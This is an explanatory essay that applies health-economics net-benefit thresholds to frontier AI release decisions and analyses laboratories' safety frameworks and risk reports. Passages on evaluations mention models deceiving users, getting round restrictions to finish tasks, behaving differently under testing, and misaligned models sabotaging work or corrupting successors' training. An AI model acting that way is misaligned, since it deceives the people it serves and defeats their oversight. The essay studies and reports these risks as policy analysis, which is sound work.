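# Net-benefit thresholds as release rules for frontier AI models

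## The adoption rule in health care and the release decision in AI

A net-benefit threshold is an exchange rate that puts the good and bad effects of a choice into one unit, so that the decision-maker can add them up and act on whether the total is positive or negative. Health services use such thresholds to decide whether to pay for a new drug or device. A company that has just built a powerful AI model faces a roughly similar decision. Releasing the model will help many people, but it may also help someone do serious damage, and the evidence about the damage is incomplete. Can the company use a single threshold to decide, on such uncertain evidence, whether to release the model or hold it back?

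Health economists worked out the arithmetic, and found many of its faults, long before anyone had such a model to release.

### Health, cost and the comparator

When a health service with a fixed budget pays for one treatment, it has less money for others. To compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug, it needs a common measure of health, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent. Analysts give each state of health a utility, where 0 is death and 1 is full health, and multiply it by the time a patient spends in that state, so two years at a utility of 0.5 make one QALY. The utilities come from surveys in which people choose, for example, between ten years in poor health and two in excellent health (Abbott, Wilson and colleagues, 2022, *Economic evaluation*).

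*A Clinician's Guide to Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Detsky and Naglie, 1990) illustrates the effect of adjusting for quality of life by comparing two treatments for a disease such as lung cancer. Surgery followed by aggressive chemotherapy costs $20,000 and gives 4.5 years of life at a utility of 0.80, or 3.6 QALYs. Surgery alone costs $10,000 and gives 3.5 years at 0.90, or 3.15 QALYs. The chemotherapy adds a year of life but only 0.45 QALYs, because patients who have it feel worse for all the time they live. It therefore costs an extra $10,000 per year of life gained, or $22,222 per QALY gained.

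That last figure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it brings. Both are measured against an alternative that economists call the comparator, which is normally whatever patients get now. Detsky and Naglie point out that for liver transplantation the only alternative was to let patients die of liver disease, which makes the calculation very different from a comparison of two blood-pressure pills. Abbott and colleagues warn against using a sham treatment as the comparator, because no health service would ever offer one and so the result doesn't help anyone make a real choice.

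In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes these comparisons. When it recommends that the National Health Service (NHS) fund a treatment, the NHS must normally do so within three months. In its appraisal manual, last updated in March 2026, NICE (2022) tells its committees to be guided by established NHS practice when choosing the comparator. Even a practice that is poor value can qualify if doctors are so used to it that they will continue until something replaces it. The committees count health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers, as well as costs to the NHS and social services, but not lost productivity at work. Calculating the ratio therefore involves considerable judgement before anyone compares it with a threshold.

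### From the ratio to net benefit

The threshold, written λ, is the most a health service will pay for one QALY, whether it rests on what the money would otherwise buy or on a minister's direction. Write ΔC for the extra cost of a treatment and ΔE for the extra health in QALYs. The health service should adopt a treatment that improves health at extra cost if

ΔC / ΔE < λ

Since ΔE is positive here, one can multiply both sides by it and then subtract ΔC:

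λΔE − ΔC > 0

The left-hand side is the net monetary benefit: the health gained, valued in money, minus the extra cost. Dividing through by λ gives the same condition in units of health:

ΔE − ΔC / λ > 0

The net health benefit is the health that the new patients gain minus the health that other patients give up. The health given up, ΔC / λ, is what the same money would have bought at the threshold rate. NICE interprets a positive net health benefit as an overall gain in population health.

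Take an invented treatment that costs £12,000 more than existing care and gains 0.4 of a QALY. Its ratio is £30,000 per QALY.

| Threshold (λ) | Value of the health gained | Extra cost | Net monetary benefit | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 | −£2,000 | −0.08 QALY |
| £35,000 | £14,000 | £12,000 | +£2,000 | +0.06 QALY |

The treatment, patients and evidence are the same in both rows. Only the value of a QALY differs, and on these figures it determines whether the treatment is adopted.

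Nobody knows ΔC and ΔE exactly, so analysts use expected values, averaging over the plausible costs and effects. The software package *hesim* (2021) applies the rule in this form: the new treatment is preferable if its expected net monetary benefit, relative to the old one, is above zero. The formula is still in everyday use, and *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath, 2026) starts from it to work out which medical research is worth paying for.

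### Where ratios break down

The choice between the two forms of the rule matters because they agree only when the new treatment is better and more expensive. In *Net Health Benefits*, Stinnett and Mullahy (1998) proposed the newer form because a confidence interval around the ratio, the usual way of expressing uncertainty, is inappropriate in many situations.

One problem with the ratio is that a negative value can describe either a good treatment or a bad one. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that one treatment saves £5,000 and gains 0.25 of a QALY, while another costs £5,000 more and loses 0.25 of a QALY. Both have a ratio of −£20,000 per QALY, although the health service should plainly take the first and refuse the second. At a λ of £25,000, their net monetary benefits are +£11,250 and −£11,250. Negative ratios can also mislead when a treatment is already known to be both better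 and cheaper. If the first treatment gained 0.5 of a QALY for the same saving, its ratio would move closer to zero, to −£10,000, although the treatment had improved.

The ratio can also mislead, less obviously, when a treatment is cheaper and slightly worse. A treatment that saves £12,000 and loses 0.4 of a QALY has a ratio of +£30,000, the same as the treatment in the table, but the service should accept this one only if the ratio is *above* λ, because it wants a large saving for each QALY it gives up. Net monetary benefit needs no such reversal, because a positive value still favours acceptance. It is +£2,000 when λ is £25,000 and −£2,000 when λ is £35,000.

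Uncertainty makes this worse, because an estimate can straddle two of these cases. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) works through an example from the Canadian Implantable Defibrillator Study. The trial compared a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm with a drug, amiodarone, in people who had survived a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Among the first 430 patients, the device cost C$49,115 more per patient and added 0.23 of a year of life, or about C$214,000 per life-year (not adjusted for quality of life). The investigators were fairly sure of the cost but much less sure of the benefit, which had a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 of a year lost to 0.57 of a year gained.

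Dividing the cost by each of those values gives a ratio of about C$86,000 at the favourable end. The ratio rises without limit as the gain shrinks towards zero. Once the gain becomes a loss, the ratio is negative, rising from minus infinity to roughly −C$409,000 at the unfavourable end. A proper statistical method, which also allows for the uncertainty in cost, gives much the same limits, C$86,800 and −C$408,000. The values between these limits, including those near zero, are exactly the ones that the trial makes implausible, whereas an ordinary interval contains the plausible values.

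Net monetary benefit has no such discontinuity. Briggs and colleagues use an illustrative λ of C$100,000 per life-year, which gives a best estimate for the device of about −C$26,000 per patient. If the cost stays at its average and only the survival gain varies, the result falls continuously from about +C$8,000 to −C$61,000 as the gain shrinks.

The defibrillator was not an isolated case. *Problems with interval estimates of the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* (1999) reported simulations in which some of the methods then available produced intervals that missed the true ratio too often, or had other faults. The problems were most prominent when the ratio was large and the true difference in effect was small compared with its standard error.

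Subtraction also shows scale, which the ratio hides. A treatment that costs £120 more and gains 0.004 of a QALY has the same £30,000 ratio as the one in the table, but at a λ of £25,000 adopting it wastes £20 per patient rather than £2,000. Eckermann (2024), in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, notes that one can also sum net benefits over several kinds of effect and compare any number of options consistently, which ratios do not allow.

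Fryback, Siegel and colleagues (1997), in *The Negative Side of Cost-effectiveness Analysis-Reply*, accepted Stinnett and Mullahy's point about negative ratios but remarked that the talk of net benefit sounded like cost-benefit analysis. That older method converts every outcome into money, and Detsky and Naglie report that many investigators avoided it because the conversion depends on contested value judgements. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, suspects that the early preference for ratios was shrewd for this reason. An analyst could publish a ratio and leave a committee to put a price on life in private.

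This defence of ratios is weaker than it looks, because nobody can act on a ratio without a λ, which sets a price on a QALY. O'Mahony makes the better argument that ratios help readers notice a generous threshold. He recalls American studies that declared treatments cost-effective at well over $100,000 per QALY, and on reading further he found that the analysts had assumed a threshold of $200,000. He could catch this because the studies reported the ratio, whereas net benefit alone would have hidden the threshold in the result. He would keep both measures. Reporting net benefit at more than one threshold is a partial remedy, and NICE asks for it at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

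### What the committee adds

NICE considers more than whether the net benefit is positive, and says it has no precise maximum cost-effectiveness ratio above which a treatment automatically fails. To set one, it would need to know the costs and health effects of everything else the NHS could do with the money, and it does not. When the most plausible ratio is below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, a range that NICE raised in 2026, the committee must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits the QALY does not capture and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case.

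The invented treatment, at £30,000 per QALY, falls midway between the two thresholds, where these other considerations can affect the decision. Some of them are applied as numerical weights. If patients with a condition lose between 12 and 18 QALYs over the rest of their lives, the committee may count each QALY gained as 1.2. The treatment's 0.4 QALYs then become 0.48, worth £12,000 at the lower threshold, so it breaks even instead of falling £2,000 short. For the most severe conditions the weight is 1.7, and the treatment comes out £5,000 ahead.

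Health care decisions also take account of considerations other than the threshold. Detsky and Naglie described the question of who gains and who loses as an often overriding step in health policy. A net-benefit total does not show this, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. People therefore use the threshold as a guide when they make the decision, and they must give reasons when they depart from it.

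### The decision to release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs that a company trains on large amounts of text and other data, and then trains further to follow instructions. They write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and people in the field call these companies laboratories. The comparison with health care is awkward because these models are general-purpose. A regulator licenses a drug for particular conditions and NICE appraises it for particular patients, but a model is released for almost every use at once, including many that its makers have not thought of.

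Releasing a model means making it available to the public. Laboratories usually keep the model on computers they control, and people use it through an app or through a connection that lets other companies build it into their products. The laboratory can then watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Some laboratories also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy, alter and run the model, and nobody can withdraw it.

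Holding a model means keeping it from the public, though the laboratory's own staff may still use it. Staged release is a middle option between holding a model and releasing it to everyone, in which selected users get the model first. For example, a laboratory might give a model that is good at finding software flaws to software maintainers, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers have the same tool.

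The evidence for this decision comes mostly from tests that the laboratory or outside evaluators run beforehand. In capability tests, they try to establish whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding an untrained person through the steps of growing a pathogen. In some of these tests, much as in a clinical trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary internet search. The difference between their results shows how much the model helps. If the model performs poorly, that is only mildly reassuring, because better instructions or tools might have drawn more out of it.

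Tests of behaviour measure what a model *tends* to do. Evaluators put it in situations where it could, for example, deceive a user or get round a restriction to finish a task, and count how often it does. The difficulty is that a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Other tests cover safeguards. Laboratories train their models to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous answers, monitor accounts and guard the weights against theft. Specialists known as red-teamers attack these protections and report what they got through and how long it took. If they fail, the result shows that the protections held against those attackers in the time they had, but it is weaker evidence about everyone who will try after release.

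None of these tests measures harm. The defibrillator investigators recorded how long patients lived and what their care cost. AI evaluators record answers to test questions, rates of bad behaviour and hours of effort, and someone still has to estimate real-world injuries or losses from those figures. The analogy with health care is weakest here. The arithmetic carries over more easily, and the case against ratios may be even stronger for AI. A new model might add very little to the danger people can already cause, or might even reduce it if it helps defenders of computer systems more than attackers. An analyst who divided the benefit of release by the added harm would then be dividing by a number close to zero, possibly a negative one, as the defibrillator analysts were.

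The word "threshold" has more than one meaning in AI safety. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a laboratory requires stronger safeguards. A risk ceiling is a probability of severe harm that a laboratory may not exceed, whatever the benefit. A net-benefit threshold is an exchange rate between benefit and harm, so a larger benefit can justify a larger expected harm.

A net-benefit rule can lead to a different release decision about the same model than capability thresholds or a risk ceiling would. A model that provides little benefit and adds a little danger could stay below every capability threshold and well under the risk ceiling, and still fail on net benefit. A model that seemed likely to speed up the treatment of several major diseases could easily pass on net benefit even if its probability of catastrophe exceeded the risk ceiling.

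## How laboratories weigh benefit against risk today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes the aim of a net-benefit rule in its safety policy, but not the rule itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the most severe harms that advanced AI might do. In it, Anthropic says it aims to make sure the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". A health economist would recognise this aim, which takes into account people who never use the models but might be harmed by them.

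### From a promise to pause to a duty to explain

Anthropic's original policy, introduced in 2023, tied a set of safeguards to each level of dangerous ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That commitment did not take a model's benefits into account.

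Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

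Anthropic's policy still sets capability thresholds for four kinds of models: those that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, those that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones, those with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, and those that could automate research, especially AI research. But crossing a threshold no longer automatically triggers a hold. For each threshold, Anthropic describes the safeguards it plans and recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

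Anthropic's policy still includes one commitment to hold back a model, and it depends on competitors. If Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The obligation lapses if the company stops believing it has a significant lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in the policy's online change log that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't tell from it when the company would pause.

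Anthropic promises to explain its judgment of risks and benefits in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, judge the overall risk, and make a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

This differs from a release rule in two ways. First, NICE appraises one treatment at a time, whereas a Risk Report covers all of the company's public models together, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but it doesn't have to weigh the benefits again. Second, the reports concentrate on catastrophic risks. Anthropic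 deals with lesser harms under other policies, so a model that made fraud much easier could do considerable damage without affecting the determination.

### Marginal risk and who approves it

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the level the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If several companies already sell models that give the same dangerous help, one more such model may have a marginal risk near zero, even though the absolute risk is no lower.

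Marginal risk analysis compares a new model with rivals' models, much as a health economist compares a new treatment with existing care. Anthropic's policy defines the term less neutrally, as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument can mislead if a release pushes rivals to release more dangerous models of their own, because those added risks were not unavoidable.

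If Anthropic judges that the absolute, industry-wide risk is high and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, the policy requires it to describe what it knows of its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also analyse the benefits of continuing and say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Separately, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to that risk is small.

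At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and decide on deployment. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body the company set up to hold itself to its public mission. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

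So the extra approval depends on the type of argument, not the amount of risk. If the two officers accepted a high risk because the benefits seemed enormous, without appealing to what rivals were doing, the policy would not require the Board's approval. That gap seems strange in a rule that trades benefit against harm, because an optimistic estimate of benefit can justify a dangerous release as easily as a pessimistic view of competitors can.

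### The determination of February 2026

In February, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk, mostly as "very low". It then concluded, in a couple of sentences, that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that this work keeps the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities.

Those activities include steering AI towards especially useful work such as the life sciences, developing safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and informing governments and the public. As examples, Anthropic reported that it gave nonprofits discounts of 70–75% and that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific databases and tools in the previous 28 days. It also said it had published methods for training and auditing models and had supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Anthropic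 did not put a value on these activities in the determination.

Anthropic said it was counting only its "differential impacts", those beyond the effects of the industry as a whole. This is the right approach, because a benefit that users would have got from another company's model isn't a benefit of Anthropic's. But it compares these impacts with a world in which Anthropic is no longer at the frontier. That comparison can help to determine whether the company should keep building frontier models. It doesn't show whether releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was better than holding it for three months, since Anthropic could presumably have survived a short delay and continued advising governments.

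Anthropic acknowledged that its work may speed up AI development elsewhere, for example when other developers train their models on Claude's outputs. It called such effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and treated them as a caveat to its finding of low risk. The company also said that it might rely more on its discussion of benefits if risks rose.

### The determination of August 2026

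Between the two main reports, Anthropic assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then raised several of the risk ratings. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives a detailed and often critical account of all 186 pages of that edition.

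| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known types: very low but not negligible. Novel types: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims or reasoning that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising that rating. According to Mowshowitz, the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz himself would have been inclined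 to say "medium". Three researchers at the evaluation organisation METR also assessed this part of the analysis in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though they worked only from the company's own report and Anthropic could veto publication.

Anthropic also decided that one of its February ratings for biological and chemical weapons should have been "low" instead of "very low". It had discovered that, for eleven months, its filters against biological-weapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. The people who wrote the February determination had therefore unknowingly relied on a rating that was too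 favourable.

Anthropic again found that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test. Its list of benefits now included its handling of Mythos Preview (an extended delay and a restricted programme called Project Glasswing), its support for some AI laws, its refusal to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its publication of information about risks. Mowshowitz saw some merit in these claims but said Anthropic could not be objective about them. He thought a good part of the case was that other companies would behave worse.

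The benefits may have exceeded the risks in both months, since a small increase from a very low risk need not reverse a sensible decision. But Anthropic publishes neither a ratio nor a threshold, so readers can't tell how much worse the ratings would have to get before it concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. They also can't check the comparison as O'Mahony checked the American studies.

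### Where there are numbers

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic defines "expected" damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms. A net-benefit rule needs the same quantity. The company says that it sometimes estimates this roughly and sometimes reasons informally. It uses the results to decide which threats deserve most attention, but does not weigh them against the benefits.

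By August it had gone further with misalignment. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic treats this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For each source of misalignment, it breaks the risk down as follows:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm expected if it does × fraction not prevented

In a hypothetical case where a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and would do $1 trillion of damage, and safeguards are expected to prevent half of it, the expected harm is $50 million. But the headings of the August report give the terms in words. Anthropic argues, for example, that severe and pervasive misalignment which its tests have missed is "very unlikely", and that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases can't be multiplied, so the formula organises the argument but doesn't produce an amount.

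According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives numerical estimates of the risk from biological weapons. It considers well-resourced groups that might try to create a pathogen much worse than COVID-19. It gives each group a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1–10% chance of succeeding, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The overall estimates he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times as high at each end, as one would expect with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of these probabilities are too low.

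Anthropic notes that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that figure is $200 billion, for illustration, the event itself would cost $20 trillion, and the range of probabilities above gives an expected loss of between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Anthropic also thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. A release rule would be hard to apply to a harm estimate whose upper end is 400 times its lower end. These estimates also cover the whole threat, while a release decision requires knowing how much the particular model would change them.

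There are many figures for individual benefits but no total. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* records that people defending computer systems had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office could produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, rather than up to a day. Adding these benefits together would require deciding what an averted cyberattack or a faster outbreak report is worth, and how much of that benefit another company's model would have provided anyway. The determinations also don't state how much benefit would outweigh a given amount of harm. Anthropic has the beginnings of an estimate of harm, a list of benefits and a verdict, but it has not published a calculation connecting them.

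### A model that stayed inside

The August report also revealed a model that Anthropic was not going to release. The company called it Model 2 and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its leading model at the time. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that had come up in the company's own work. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

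Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. It did not say that the model had failed the risk-benefit determination. Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it was specialised for internal work or was too dangerous to release. The published determination concerns the company's activities as a whole, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

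Holding the model back from release didn't remove the risk either. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for programming and other work, and several of the dangers that most worry the company, such as a model corrupting the training of its successors, arise inside the laboratory. Anthropic did review the model before its staff began using it, and started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. A rule that compares release with holding therefore can't assume that holding has no expected harm. It should count the harm that release would add to any harm the model might do inside the company.

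### Capability thresholds at other laboratories

Other leading laboratories have relied more on capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At "Critical" capability, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework has no net-benefit test, so a large benefit does not lower the standard for safeguards. Marginal risk can also matter, because OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

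In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under a capability threshold, a company facing this uncertainty slows down until it can show that the dangerous ability is absent or that it has adequate safeguards. A company following a net-benefit rule would weigh how likely the ability was and how much harm it would do against what the public would lose by waiting, and might well release the model while still unsure how likely the ability was.

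Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, Google can make it generally available only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives senior managers the decision. Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk without reducing the risk, and would stop developing one it rated "critical". A model counts as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta has to compare what people could do with and without it. Neither framework states how much benefit would compensate for a given increase in risk.

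## Writing the release rule

In health economics, the closest match to releasing a frontier model is adopting a cheaper treatment that leaves patients slightly worse off, which is worthwhile only if it saves enough money.

B is the expected benefit of a release, in money, and H is its expected harm (the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size). A health service adopts a treatment if λΔE − ΔC is above zero. For a release, the benefit replaces the cost saving, so ΔC = −B, and the harm replaces the lost health, so ΔE = −H. The net monetary benefit is then B − λH.

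But λ is a price for QALYs, and a model can also do harm that QALYs don't capture, such as shutting down a bank's computers. The release rule needs a more general price, v, the money value of one unit of harm. The laboratory should release the model if

B − vH > 0

Any unit of harm will do, provided v is the price of that unit.

B and H must be measured as differences from the same comparator. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring benefits worth 10 and harm worth 6, but that a rival's model already on sale brings 8 of that benefit and 5 of that harm anyway. The release has a net benefit of 10 − 6 = 4 compared with a world that has neither model, but only 2 − 1 = 1 compared with the world as it is. A laboratory that took its benefit from the first comparison and its harm from the second would get 10 − 1 = 9, and almost any model would pass if assessed this way.

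### More than two options

The rule above is a yes-or-no test, but a laboratory has options other than releasing a model or withholding it. The table lists five options, with invented figures measured relative to a full hold.

| Option | Who can use the model | Benefit (B) | Value of harm (vH) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Anyone | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Release with restrictions | Anyone, but filters block dangerous requests | 9 | 2 | 7 |
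| Staged release | Selected users first | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Internal use only | The laboratory's staff | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Full hold | Nobody except testers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unrestricted release passes the yes-or-no test here, but it would be a mistake because moving to it from restricted release adds 1 unit of benefit and 5 units of harm. When there are several options, the laboratory should choose the one with the largest net benefit. It can miss that option if it compares release only with a full hold.

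Announcements often leave it unclear which option a company has chosen. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause rules out the first two rows of the table but is compatible with any of the other three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but far less is known about how they decide to use a model internally.

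### Harm per unit of capability

Laboratories measure what their models can do all the time, and hardly ever put a money value on the benefits. It is therefore tempting to let capability stand in for benefit. Let K be the capability that a new model adds, in points on some index of test scores, and suppose that every point is worth the same amount of money, b. Then B = bK, and the rule becomes

bK − vH > 0

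Adding vH to both sides and dividing by vK gives

H / K < b / v

The right-hand side is the harm-per-capability threshold, τ, the maximum expected harm the laboratory will accept per unit of added capability. If b is 3 and v is 10, τ is 0.3, and a model that adds 10 points passes if its expected harm is below 3. Equivalently, the laboratory holds a model back when doing so avoids more than τ of expected harm per unit of capability given up.

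This has some appeal because nobody has to state separate values for a point and a harm, only the rate at which they would trade one for the other. A company could also publish τ in advance, and outsiders could check later releases against it.

The derivation only works if K is positive. Suppose a laboratory wants to replace a public model with one that is 2 points weaker and does 1 unit less harm. H/K is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.3 and so seems to call for a hold. But the net benefit is −6 + 10 = +4, so the laboratory should make the switch. Dividing by a negative K reverses the inequality, as also happens with cost-effectiveness ratios when a treatment is cheaper and less effective. Without a correction, the rule would penalise a company for replacing a dangerous model with a safer one.

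### Why capability is a poor stand-in for benefit

Even when K is positive, capability produces benefit only when people use it for something worthwhile that they couldn't otherwise do as well. All five options in the table above involve the same model, so K is the same in every row, while the benefit ranges from 0 to 10. A rule based on K therefore can't distinguish a model with a billion users from the same model on a disconnected computer.

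The same capability also produces harm, and the harm may grow faster than the capability does. A stronger model might help more attackers and let each of them do more damage. If both effects are proportional to K, harm grows with K². For example, if H = 0.04K², then H/K is 0.04K, which rises with K.

| Added capability (K) | Expected harm (H) | H/K | Net benefit (3K − 10H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | +2.6 |
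| 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 | +5.6 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 0.28 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.40 | −10.0 |

A laboratory can't assume that a comfortable ratio for a small release will hold for a large one. It also can't use the ratio to choose between releases that pass. The 1-point model has the lowest ratio, but the 4-point model has more than twice its net benefit.

These figures still don't account for disagreement about how to measure K, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. For example, we could measure the added capability of two invented releases, X and Y, in two ways: by an index of test scores, and by the length of the tasks the model can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work.

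| | Release X | Release Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gain on the index | 10 points | 5 points |
| Harm per point | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gain in task length | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Harm per hour | 2 | about 0.19 |

The laboratory would release X and hold Y with a threshold of 0.25 per point, and do the opposite with a threshold of 1 per hour. Converting hours to minutes wouldn't change either decision, as long as τ and everything else were converted too. But points and hours are not proportional to each other, so benefit can't be proportional to both, and may well be proportional to neither. Someone has to estimate what people would actually do with X and Y, and that estimate gives them B, so they no longer need K.

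### Averaging the ratio

Uncertainty adds another problem. Before a release, nobody knows exactly how much capability a model will add in practice or how much harm it will do, so the laboratory will have several estimates to combine. It could average H/K across the estimates, or it could average H and K separately and then divide, and the two methods give different answers.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, illustrates the point with a fixed cost that buys either 1 QALY or 10, with equal chances. The two possible costs per QALY average 0.55 of the fixed cost, but dividing the fixed cost by the average gain of 5.5 QALYs gives 0.18. Suppose, similarly, that a release has an expected harm of 1 in either case and the model adds either 1 point or 10, with equal chances. At a threshold of 0.3, the release fails if the rule uses the average ratio, 0.55, but passes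 if it uses the ratio of averages, 0.18. The release also passes on net benefit, which is 3 × 5.5 − 10 × 1 = +6.5.

In *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) settled whether health economists should prefer the ratio of averages or the average of ratios. They showed that the ratio of averages follows directly from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. Nobody had derived the average of ratios from first principles, and they found that it was internally inconsistent and could lead to wasteful choices. The economist Andrews has since argued that presenting uncertain evidence to a committee as ratios rather than as net benefits may cause the committee to make mistakes.

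If harm and capability vary independently, the error is on the safe side, because averaging the ratios always makes a release look as bad as it is or worse. But harm and capability are unlikely to be independent. In the earlier case where H = 0.04K², if the model again adds either 1 point or 10, the ratios are 0.04 and 0.4, and their average, 0.22, passes. Average harm divided by the average capability gain is 2.02/5.5, or 0.37, which fails. The net benefit is 16.5 − 20.2 = −3.7. Averaging the ratios would lead the laboratory to release a model that it should hold, because the average gives too little weight to the case in which the model turns out to be both very capable and very harmful.

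A laboratory can therefore use the harm-per-capability threshold only when added capability is positive, benefit is proportional to added capability on the chosen scale, and the analyst averages harm and added capability before dividing one by the other. A laboratory that could confirm the proportionality would already know the benefit and could use B − vH directly.

### The choice of comparator

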